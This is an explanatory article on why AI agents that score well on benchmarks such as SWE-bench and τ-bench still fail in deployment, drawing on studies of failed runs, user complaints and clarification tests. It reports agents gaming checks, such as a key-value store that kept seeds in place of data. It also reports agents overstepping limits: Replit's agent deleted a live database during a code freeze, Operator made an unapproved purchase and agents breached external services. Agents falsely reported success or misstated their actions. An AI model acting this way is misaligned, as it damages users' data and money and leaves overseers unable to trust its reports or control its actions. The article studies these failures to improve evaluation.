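# Why agent failures on benchmarks differ from failures in deployment

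## What an agent benchmark measures and what a deployment asks for

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser or a company's software. Developers and buyers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with an environment to work in and a rule for scoring the result. In deployment, an agent handles real requests in real systems, where its actions have consequences. An agent that passes most of a benchmark's tasks can still fail often in deployment, sometimes in ways that no benchmark task would bring out. Much of the difference comes from how people build benchmarks.

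### A store that kept no data

At the AI Conference in 2026, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, described a coding agent that had made a key-value store roughly six times faster. A key-value store is a simple database that saves each value under a key and returns it when a program requests it. The agent's version passed its tests, but *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it had stopped storing the data.

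*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), from Stoica's group, describes a project in which language-model agents wrote whole key-value stores from scratch, then tested and revised them in a loop, with speed as the score. The test traffic came from YCSB, a standard workload generator for databases, which computes each value from its key and a small seed. In one run, speed did not improve for about 12 rounds and then jumped about sixfold. A human reviewer found the gain surprising, read the code, and found a random-number generator in the part that handles reads. The store was keeping a 16-byte seed for each key instead of the value, which it recomputed on every request. The correctness checks passed because the bytes it returned matched the bytes the client had written.

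The paper's example specification illustrates what such a shortcut can gain. It requires 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 GB, with a memory budget of 8 GB. The same number of 16-byte seeds takes 4 GB, so the store can keep them in memory and avoid slow disk access.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal, Stoica and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to separate two ways a test can mislead. The requirement gap is whatever people want from the software that its written specification fails to capture. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values clients supply, because nobody thought they needed to. The model gap is the difference between the conditions a test assumes and those the software meets in use. ("Model" here means a picture of the operating environment, not a language model.) In this case, the test values were predictable, unlike real customers'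 data.

Fixing one gap would have left the other open. If the specification had included the missing sentence, the recomputing store would still have passed because the test values were predictable. Unpredictable values would have caught this shortcut, but the specification would still have lacked the requirement, and another shortcut might have passed the new tests. Liu and colleagues recommend hidden randomness in the values, together with checks that restart the store or limit its memory so that data it never saved goes missing.

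The same project also produced failures of both kinds in which no agent had exploited anything. Given an "8 GB memory budget", one agent built a store that used 8.0 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of testing. An engineer would have left some headroom, but the specification did not require it. After the researchers added that requirement, the same agent left about 15% free. The tests missed other defects because each measured run lasted only 30 seconds. None of the stores reclaimed old space, since nothing filled up in that time. Several would have shut themselves down on reaching a fixed size limit, and one silently overwrote old keys. These stores had beaten the best existing systems on all 18 specifications the researchers tried.

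Krentsel and colleagues distinguish both gaps from weak tests, which miss cases where a program breaks a written requirement under the assumed conditions. More tests, or ideally a mathematical proof, can fix that, but neither helps when the requirement or the assumed conditions are wrong. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about software that agents write: checking a program against its specification cannot show that the specification was the right one. It relies on human approval to address the requirement gap and on evidence from the running system to address the model gap.

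The agents in the store case received the score after each round and could work toward it. On many agent benchmarks, the agent never sees the tests that grade it, which makes it harder to tailor its work to them within a single attempt, but the two gaps remain.

### The parts of a benchmark

An agent benchmark has five parts. The request states the task. The environment is the files, programs and data the agent works with. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits. The checker is the automated test that decides whether the agent passed a task. The metric turns those decisions into a score, most often the pass rate, which is the share of tasks the checker marks as solved, usually from one attempt each. A fault in any part can look like a fault in the agent. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and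 Bedar, 2026) gives the example of a task whose text omits a file path that the checker later assumes, so the task measures whether the agent can guess the path.

SWE-bench is a benchmark of software repair built from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 popular open-source Python projects. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes on GitHub. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, along with those that would not install or run. That left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the original pull requests. The procedure is sensible, but it selects for work that someone described in writing, that someone finished,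 and whose result a test can check.

One of these tasks concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Django checks usernames against a text pattern. The pattern ended in a dollar sign, which in Python also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The human fix replaced the dollar sign, in two places, with a symbol that matches only the very end of the text. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and must produce a change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that two sets of hidden tests then determine the result: tests that fail on the old code and should now pass, and tests of other functions that should still pass. A company that runs such a site would also have to decide what to do about accounts whose names already end in a line break, but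 the score doesn't depend on that decision.

In 2023 the best model resolved 1.96% of the SWE-bench tasks. By February 2026 the top score had reached 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had screened for clear wording and fair tests. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on this subset, citing faulty tests and the leak of solutions into training data.

τ-bench is a benchmark of customer service, in which the agent talks with a simulated customer, looks up and changes records through a set of tools, and has to follow a written company policy. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with a second language model playing the customer. In one retail task a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of the two,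 she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The right outcome is therefore a return of the bottle and nothing else. The checker compares the final database with the expected one and searches the agent's messages for the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

Such a checker works only if each task has a single right outcome, and Yao and colleagues worked hard to ensure this. They ran each retail task more than 40 times, examined the ones agents rarely or never passed, and revised the customers' instructions until they were certain no ambiguity remained. The agent still has to ask questions, because the simulated customer does not reveal everything at once, but the answers come from one fixed set of wishes. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that a pass may not be enough for real success. For example, an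 agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei Davis to confirm would have passed despite breaking the policy.

| Part | SWE-bench | τ-bench | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The text of an issue that someone later resolved | A simulated customer with fixed wishes | Whatever the user writes, with context left out and wishes that may change |
| Environment | A snapshot of one public project that installs and runs | A small database and, in retail, 15 tools with predictable responses | Live systems, private code and other people's changes |
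| Harness | Chosen by whoever runs the test | A conversation loop, the tools and a policy text | A product with the company's own instructions and tools |
| Checker | Hidden tests | The expected database and required figures in the messages | People who accept, correct or reject the work, sometimes long afterwards |
| Metric | Share of tasks resolved | Share of tasks passed | Worth of the accepted work, less the cost of failures and supervision |

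### From a pass rate to success in the field

A formula makes the comparison more exact. Let c stand for a set of working conditions: how clear the request is, what state the systems are in, which harness runs the agent. Let w(c) be the share of real work done under c, so that the shares add up to one. Then:

**Field success = Σ over c of w(c) × P(outcome accepted | c)**

Here P(outcome accepted | c) is the probability that the people responsible accept the result when the agent works under c. A benchmark estimates a different quantity:

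**P(checker passes | clear request, clean environment)**

The benchmark uses a checker's verdict instead of human acceptance, and it tests the agent under one favorable set of conditions instead of the full weighted range found in deployment. The requirement gap accounts for the use of a checker and for the absence of unclear requests. The model gap accounts for the other conditions that the test environment leaves out.

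Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) makes the point about weights in terms of distributions. The benchmark's tasks come from public code in well-known frameworks, while a company's tasks come from code with private libraries and house conventions. The article goes too far in concluding that a score carries no information about work the benchmark did not test. An agent that cannot repair a well-described bug in Django is unlikely to repair a badly described one in private code, and the article recommends using scores to weed out weak models. High scores are harder to interpret, since two agents at 88% and 92% may well rank in the opposite order on a company's own tasks.

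The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent passes 80% of its tasks. Reviewers turn down some patches that pass every test, so assume they accept 85% of the work that passes. Checkers also reject some sound work, so assume reviewers would accept 10% of the work that fails. The acceptance rate under the benchmark's own conditions is then 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.70. The other rows are guesses for harder conditions.

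| Conditions (all figures invented) | w(c) | P(accepted given c) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear request, clean environment | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Unclear request, clean environment | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Clear request, messy environment | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Unclear request, messy environment | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| All work | 1.00 | | 0.50 |

The agent's 80% pass rate on the benchmark falls to a 50% acceptance rate in deployment. Ten of the thirty lost percentage points come from the difference between the checker and the reviewer, and twenty come from the mix of conditions. A team that did 70% of its work under the first row's conditions and 10% under each of the others would accept 61% of the same agent's work. Two companies can therefore accurately report quite different experiences with the same product.

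In practice, nobody can fill in the whole table. A company can estimate some of the weights from its past requests, but Krentsel and colleagues argue that no procedure can establish before deployment that the list of conditions is complete, because the world outside the test keeps changing. Their example is a program that passes its tests and runs correctly until a driver update leaves it with too little memory. The formula also counts every failure equally, whether the agent misworded an email or deleted a customer's records.

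Agents can also do better in deployment than on a benchmark. A benchmark usually counts one attempt without feedback, whereas a user can clarify the request, correct a mistake and ask again. In the invented example, if one round of correction fixes half of the failures in every row, acceptance rises from 50% to 75%, and a second equally effective round raises it to 87.5%, above the benchmark score. Acceptance doesn't measure whether the corrections were worth the user's time. Checkers can also understate an agent's ability. OpenAI found that the tests for one SWE-bench task import a function by a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The harness can shift the difference in either direction, since a model with a lower benchmark score may handle a particular company's many tools and long instructions better.

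Retries help only where the user notices the error and can still undo it. A developer can send back a faulty patch before it reaches customers, but a payment to the wrong account may be unrecoverable by the time anyone notices. Krentsel and colleagues propose that an agent that has a question and nobody to answer it should take only reversible actions, such as working on an isolated copy of the system.

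## The failures that benchmarks show and the failures that users report

Researchers who sort failed benchmark runs mostly find wrong or unfinished work. Users complain about that too, but they also describe agents that ignored an instruction, made changes nobody had asked for, or reported work they hadn't done. Some of this difference comes from the two settings, and some from what the researchers studying each one chose to count.

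### What failed benchmark runs contain

Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, ran three small coding models in six harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of the 1,800 runs, 1,100 failed. Two language models then reviewed the record of each failed run and assigned it to the first category that fitted, in this order:

- **Exchange breakdown (7.5%).** The model and the harness stopped communicating properly, or the harness lost a finished patch.
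- **Loop or exhausted budget (35.1%).** The agent stalled, repeated useless actions or ran out of steps or tokens before it finished.
- **Wrong location (11.7%).** The patch changed none of the files that the human fix had changed.
- **Insufficient validation (12.8%).** The agent declared success without adequate checks, or ignored results that contradicted it.
- **Wrong or incomplete fix (32.9%).** The agent finished a patch in at least one of the right files, but the patch failed the tests.

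The order affects the counts, since a run in which the agent misread the bug and then kept repeating the same steps counts as a loop. The reviewing models disagreed on 316 runs, which a further review settled. The mix of failures also changed with the harness. For one model, loops and exhausted budgets made up 95% of the failures in one harness and 32% in another. The percentages therefore describe these 18 combinations, and larger models may well fail in other proportions.

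Runs often end because they hit the test's own limits. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), a test of tool use under fixed budgets, 3,725 of 20,408 attempts failed. Half of the failures exceeded the budget for the attempt or the limit on calls, and another 28.7% hit a cap on the model's output. Only 5.5% reached a wrong conclusion. Automatic labels can hide this. In 849 failures, the agent called no tool, and 838 of those hit the output cap, but the scoring program labeled all 849 "selection", which suggests that the agent chose the wrong tool.

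*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and groups more than sixty named error types into six clusters: faulty tool calls, plans that break their constraints, declining performance over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, unsafe actions, and faults in the measurement itself. In planning, an agent can handle each part of a task and still fail the task as a whole. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under many constraints, GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met single constraints far more often. Later systems that used outside programs to verify the plans reached about 65%.

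*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports similar rates of tool errors in successful and failed tasks, so agents must usually have recovered from these errors. How an agent responds to an error seems to matter more than whether one occurs. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which tested agents with unreliable tools, agents kept calling tools heavily without recovering in 48.6% of the failed runs and gave up early in 26.7%.

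Some agents stop just before finishing a task. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, describes a task in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to book a ride. The model reported the fare and arrival time correctly, but stopped after eight steps without pressing the final "Request" button.

### What users report

Developers' objections offer one view of how agents fail in real sessions. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 coding sessions that developers had made public, from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to find where developers corrected the agent or pushed back, and a second pass to remove claims that the log didn't support, which left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

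The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38% of the episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and misreported its own work in 23%. An episode can count in more than one category. Faulty code, the failure that coding benchmarks are best at catching, came fourth at 18%. Overreach, or doing more than the developer requested, occurred in 10%. One developer asked for a small database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. Another asked for pagination and got infinite scroll instead of numbered pages. Some agents took a request for an explanation as permission to edit the code.

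These shares aren't directly comparable with those from benchmarks, because Zhao and colleagues counted failed runs and Tang and colleagues counted objections. A developer who fixes a bug without comment leaves no objection in the log, so the 18% for faulty code is probably too low.

Engineers at Meta avoided that problem by running classifiers over ordinary traffic, whether or not anyone had complained. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) covers about 42,800 sessions with the company's internal coding agent over five weeks. The classifiers detected misbehavior in 29% of sessions. The agent failed to follow instructions in 16%, kept failing at tool calls in 14%, made unrequested changes in 6.6% and got stuck in loops in 5.2%. So the mechanical failures common in benchmark analyses, such as failed tool calls and loops, also occur in real work. The classifiers had no category for false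 reports. Failures to follow instructions fell from 18.7% of sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.2% with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, but loops rose from 2.2% to 3.6%.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws on a broader sample of 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities. The researchers found 4,367 posts that described a failure, with 6,623 separate instances among them. The most common failure was continuing to run without making progress (15.4%), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected course of work, such as an agreed plan (11.5%), and reporting actions the agent never took (10.3%). One user counted 64 times that an agent apologized and 294 times that it tried to stop itself. The list omits wrong solutions because the researchers excluded plain failures of ability, such as not solving a coding problem.

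Much of the harm in these accounts is the user's lost time. A Reddit user who "babysat" most of an agent's actions found that the work took several times longer than doing it alone. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, 90.5% of the episodes took up developers' effort and reduced their trust but damaged no system. Among the 1,504 episodes whose resolution is visible in the log, the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3% and only after the developer pushed back in 91%. Few episodes did damage partly because developers caught the errors before they spread, and a benchmark score does not include that labor.

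### Two incidents from 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. He posted about the project daily, and on the eighth day, according to TechTarget, he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and reports and had lied about a unit test. The agent then deleted the project's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

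Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change. According to SaaStr, his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reports that when he questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorized commands and had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. It also told him, incorrectly, that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself. He still lost about 100 hours of working time, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

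Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, so a command issued during development could destroy live data. Lemkin had not realized that the database was shared. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company began separating development from production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

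The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that "production" overstates the status of a project he had put together quickly to test the tool. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model will produce a plausible reason for almost anything when asked, and this agent was wrong about the rollback. But Masad confirmed the deletion, and the shared database explains how it could have happened.

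The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes the other incident, which cost $31.43. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. He logged in to grocery services for the search, which also gave Operator access to the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it moved to Instacart, a delivery service, and Fowler walked away from his computer.

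A few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and a tip, delivery and other fees made up the rest of the charge. It reported the purchase afterwards but gave the wrong total, $19.68. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of the company's safeguards, which required it to ask for confirmation before any purchase.

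OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Operator*, reported record results on WebArena and WebVoyager, two tests of browser use. If a benchmark had set Fowler's request and checked only the price in the answer, Operator would have failed because the price was wrong. With the right price, it would have passed even though it bought the eggs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites both incidents and scores severity separately, because an accuracy score treats a harmless formatting error and a deleted file alike.

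Tang and colleagues found similar cases in the coding sessions, where 11 episodes, 0.07% of the total, involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent finalized a software release without confirmation. In another, an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later found four other services they had breached. Incident reports do not show how often such failures happen, because nobody counts the uneventful runs alongside them.

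### False reports of success

When an agent fails but reports success, the user doesn't know there is a problem to solve. In one Reddit account, an agent reported that it had updated 15 files, but in one of them it had written a function and never called it. Other developers learned that uploads, tests or deployments had failed only after the agent had declared them successful. In 28% of the false reports Tang and colleagues identified, the agent had also broken an explicit constraint, for instance by reporting that it had met a condition when the required file was missing.

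Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. False reports and broken constraints made up a growing share of developers' objections, while the shares for faulty code and misdiagnosed problems shrank. Because the total fell, this doesn't show that false reports became more common, but it suggests that agents have improved faster at writing code than at describing what they did.

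Most coding benchmarks can't measure whether an agent reports its failures accurately. SWE-bench scores only the patch, so an agent that fails gets a zero whether it says "I could not fix this" or "All done". The "insufficient validation" category comes closest, but Zhao and colleagues had to examine the run records to find those cases.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a better benchmark design, with 507 business tasks such as changing a booking or granting an employee access to an application. A checker examines the records after the agent stops and rejects wrong, missing or extra changes. On 30 of the tasks, it also examines the final response, including whether the response matches what the agent did. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 66.5% of single attempts. Many failed runs ended cleanly after valid changes to the records, so a user who saw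 only the tool calls and the reply could easily have mistaken them for successes.

### Failures that exist only in tests

Some benchmark failures have no counterpart in use. For example, the SWE-bench test that requires a function name the task never mentions rejects a working fix that a developer would accept. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026), which changes an agent's tools between runs, attributes about 20–25% of failures to infeasible expectations in the benchmark's design rather than to the agent.

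Strict output formats are harder to judge. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) found format errors, such as wrong filenames or missing fields, in 75% of failed runs. A wrong filename might not matter to a person, but it would matter if another program needed that file. In 95.4% of the failed runs, however, the agent had also failed to correctly update a calendar, an email or another real tool, so at most 4.6% could have failed on format alone.

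A benchmark records a failure when an agent reaches its step or token limit, even if the agent was making progress and a user could have told it to carry on. The limit also stops agents that are making no progress. In deployment, such an agent may run up a bill until someone intervenes.

### What users notice and what checkers register

Users miss failures too. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users short scenarios and asked whether they had encountered each failure, how serious it was and how easily they would notice it. Participants tended to expect the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). These included bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, and reporting actions that never happened. Only 5 of 17 participants had experienced a bypassed security control, which could mean either that such failures are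 rare or that users don't notice them.

Users' memories are also a poor guide to which failures they have experienced. When the researchers first asked participants for an example of a failure, about half could describe a specific one. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, though 13 of the 16 who later read about it had experienced it. The number of participants who had experienced a type of failure was also almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit.

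A checker could catch several of the hidden failures if it compared everything the agent changed with everything it should have changed. Of the eleven earlier benchmarks that Li and colleagues compare with their own, only AppWorld does this fully, and three others do it in part.

| Failure type | Can a benchmark register it? | Do users notice it? | Feature of the test that hides or creates it |
|---|---|---|---|
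| Wrong or incomplete solution | Yes, if a test covers the flaw | Usually, once they use the result | Tests that cover only part of the work hide flaws |
| Faulty tool call | In the logs; in the score only if the agent fails to recover | Mostly when it keeps happening | Scoring only the result hides errors the agent recovered from |
| Lost plan | Yes, if the result breaks a tested constraint | When they compare the result with the plan | Short tasks with few constraints hide it |
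| Stopping early | Yes | Yes, and they rate it as mild | The absence of a user to say "continue" creates some cases |
| Loop or exhausted budget | Yes, when the run reaches its limit | Yes, from the delay or the bill | Tight limits create some cases and hide the cost of a runaway agent |
| Misread intent | Rarely | Yes, on seeing the result | Clearly worded tasks hide it |
| Ignored instruction | Only if the checker tests for it | Often | Tasks with few rules about how to work hide it |
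| Action beyond the request | Only if the checker looks for extra changes | Often late | Checking only the required result hides it |
| Destructive or unauthorized action | Only if the checker looks for it | Sometimes only from the damage | A disposable environment hides the cost |
| False report of success | Only if the checker compares the message with the work | Not until they check the work | Ignoring the final message hides it |
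| Review that costs more than the work saves | No | Yes | Automated checking hides the reviewer's time |
| Sound work that the checker rejects | Yes, wrongly, as the agent's failure | It does not arise | Overly narrow tests create it |
| Task with an infeasible expectation | Yes, wrongly, as the agent's failure | They can drop or change the request | Errors in the task's design create it |

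## Requests that are unclear or incomplete

When a request allows two reasonable answers, a checker that accepts only one will fail an agent that gives the other. Benchmark builders therefore treat ambiguity as a defect and remove it, as τ-bench's builders did with their customers' instructions. The engineers who screened SWE-bench Verified dropped issues that lacked information an expert would need, as Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ambig-SWE*, a study of how agents handle vague bug reports. Some unclear prompts remain, which builders regard as errors to fix. An audit found several in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks.

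After this cleaning, a benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent knows when to ask for missing information. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly gets the same score as one that would have asked. In deployment, guesses about missing requirements are often wrong, as developers' complaints about misread intent show.

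### Where the missing information is

An agent can find some missing information by itself. A user who reports a bug rarely names the faulty file, but the agent can search the code for it. In other cases, only the user has the missing information. One database request in HiL-Bench is for a count of "quick pit stops", and nothing the agent can access defines "quick". The agent could pick a threshold and return a believable number, and the user might never learn that the agent had chosen the threshold itself.

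A request can seem complete even though its literal wording conflicts with its purpose, as with the key-value store that used up its whole memory budget and crashed. Another HiL-Bench request is for statistics on schools in northern California but names schools in southern California. An agent that follows the wording exactly will get these requests wrong.

The same request can be clear or unclear depending on what the agent can see. "Use the latest dataset" is clear enough if one folder holds dated copies, but if two teams each keep their own version, only the user knows which one to use.

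### Deciding whether to ask

An agent has to notice a gap in a request before it can ask about it, and many gaps appear only once work has begun. Trinh and colleagues tested this on database tasks by taking away the agent's tools. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database, but only about 11% when it had just the request. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss most of what it needs to know. But if an answer arrives after the agent has built the wrong thing, the agent has to build it again. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for assuming that an answer is equally useful at any point in a task.

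An agent that notices missing information should search for it before asking the user. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked right away and needed about six questions to learn roughly the same amount. DeepSeek-V2 asked for implementation details that a typical user wouldn't know. *Asking What Matters* (2026) therefore studies both how much a piece of missing information affects success and whether a user could supply it.

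If the search turns up nothing, the agent can ask, make an assumption and say so, or stop. A simple rule covers most cases. Ask when

**p × L > C**

where p is the chance that the agent's best assumption is wrong, L is the cost of acting on a wrong assumption, and C is the cost of interrupting the user. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, state the same idea in words. They include in C the user's broken concentration, the delay while the agent waits, and the trust that a user loses in an agent that asks too much.

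Suppose a manager writes "Send the report to the team", and the company has two mailing lists that fit. The agent assigns an 80% probability to the manager meaning the project list. Sending the report to the wrong list would take 30 minutes to sort out, and answering a question would take the manager 3 minutes. Guessing would lose 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes on average, which is more than the 3 minutes a question would take, so the agent should ask.

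Suppose the agent first looks through the sent mail and finds that every earlier report went to the project list. The chance of error falls to perhaps 2%, and the expected loss to 0.6 minutes. The agent should send the report and mention which list it used, which also lowers L because the manager can spot a mistake at once. But if the report contains salaries, a wrong guess might do as much harm as 1,000 lost minutes. A 2% chance of error then means an expected loss of 20 minutes, so the agent should ask. If nobody answers, it should save the email as a draft and stop.

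The rule depends on p, which the agent has to estimate. An agent that doesn't notice the gap in a request effectively sets p to zero, so it won't ask, however large the loss could be.

Agents seem to adjust how often they ask questions when they are told how available the user is. In 300 trials, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was in a live session waiting to answer, and it asked 266 questions. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124. The agent's average score for partial progress was 39.3% without any questions, 64.9% with the waiting user, and 56.0% with the executive. Describing the user as busy therefore cut the number of questions by more than half and the gain in score by about a third.

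### Experiments that remove information

Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified as a short summary, leaving out most of the code and error messages. Agents then worked from the full issue, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a simulated user who had the full issue. When required to ask the user questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many issues as it did when given the full text, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 54% as many.

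The agents asked much less when they could choose whether to ask. In a second experiment, the researchers gave them a random mix of full and summarized issues and told them they could ask if anything was unclear. Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the summarized issues, or 18% when the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that would have asked later, after exploring the code, counts as having missed that the issue was incomplete.

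Two tests from 2026 used newer models. Pu and colleagues took tasks that agents could mostly do from three existing benchmarks and deleted one or two pieces of information from each. They then ran agents several times on each variant to see whether the deletion mattered. If the agents always failed, the missing piece was critical. If they always succeeded in the same way, they could evidently infer it. This is a better test than a reader's opinion of whether a request looks vague, and it produced 285 variants.

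The effect of deleting information from a task depended heavily on what was deleted. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 still passed 91.7% of the tasks that were missing some background context, and letting it ask questions did not improve this. (These results seem to rest on only a dozen variants.) It passed only 36.7% of the tasks that were missing a constraint, such as a threshold or a time limit, and letting it ask questions raised this by 40.8 points. Vague wording could also be worse than leaving a detail out, because agents often took a phrase like "the file" as sufficient and made a confident wrong guess, whereas a complete deletion sometimes prompted a question.

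HiL-Bench is a harsher test, in which annotators put three to five gaps into each of 300 coding and database tasks and kept only gaps that an agent could neither guess nor look up. Agents could ask about the gaps through a tool named ask_human. In both tests, a task passes if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Test and task type | Model | Full information | Gaps, no questions | Gaps, questions allowed |
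|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, tool use | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| Pu and colleagues, tool use | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Pu and colleagues, coding | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| Pu and colleagues, coding | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| Trinh and colleagues, database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | near 0 | 39.3% |
| Trinh and colleagues, database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | near 0 | 35.3% |
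| Trinh and colleagues, database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | near 0 | 17.3% |
| Trinh and colleagues, coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | near 0 | 9.4% |
| Trinh and colleagues, coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | near 0 | 5.3% |
| Trinh and colleagues, coding | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | near 0 | 1.3% |

The 100% figures arise because Pu and colleagues kept only tool-use tasks that those models had already passed. On coding, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its trials and recovered everything it had lost. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing, although it guessed well enough to pass 79%. GPT-5.2 also bothered its users most, and a reviewing model judged that it asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any.

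Part of the collapse in HiL-Bench scores comes from how the benchmark defines a pass. An agent passes only if it resolves every gap, and each task has about four. If Opus 4.6 finds each gap with a probability of 0.61, independently of the others, it finds all four in 0.61⁴, or about 14%, of its attempts. It would then do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to the 39.3% it scored. Ordinary requests rarely contain four separate gaps that searching can't resolve, so the scores shouldn't be read as rates of failure in deployment. The share of gaps found is more informative. On the database tasks, it was 61% for Opus 4.6 and 23% for GPT-5.4.

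Trinh and colleagues also score agents' questions, to keep agents from asking about everything. Their measure combines the share of gaps that the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were about a gap. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking fifty questions scores only 14.5%.

Noticing a gap in a request and acting on it are separate skills. In 45% of the failures that a reviewing model labeled "alignment" errors, Opus 4.6 had written in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. Training can improve both skills. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for useful questions and a small penalty for useless ones. The trained model asked better questions and passed more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with coding tasks. Newer models may well ask more sensibly.

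### Simulated users

All three experiments needed somebody to answer the questions, and hiring people for thousands of runs is expensive. Researchers usually use a simulated user instead, which is a language model given a written role. In τ-bench, it receives the customer's goals and preferences, sees the conversation, and writes the customer's next message. The tests of clarification restrict its replies more. In HiL-Bench, a model compares each question with a list of the planted gaps and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question".

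A simulated user always knows the answer and replies at once, which makes asking questions look more useful than it is in deployment. On the other hand, a human colleague who got a clumsy question would often work out what the agent needed and volunteer it. HiL-Bench uses fixed replies, so it may undervalue broad questions.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative than the people and more alike. They tended to give all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly adapted, whereas people pushed back. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that raises agents' success rates above those they achieve with people. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator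 scored 76.0, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. The simulated users also rated the agents too generously.

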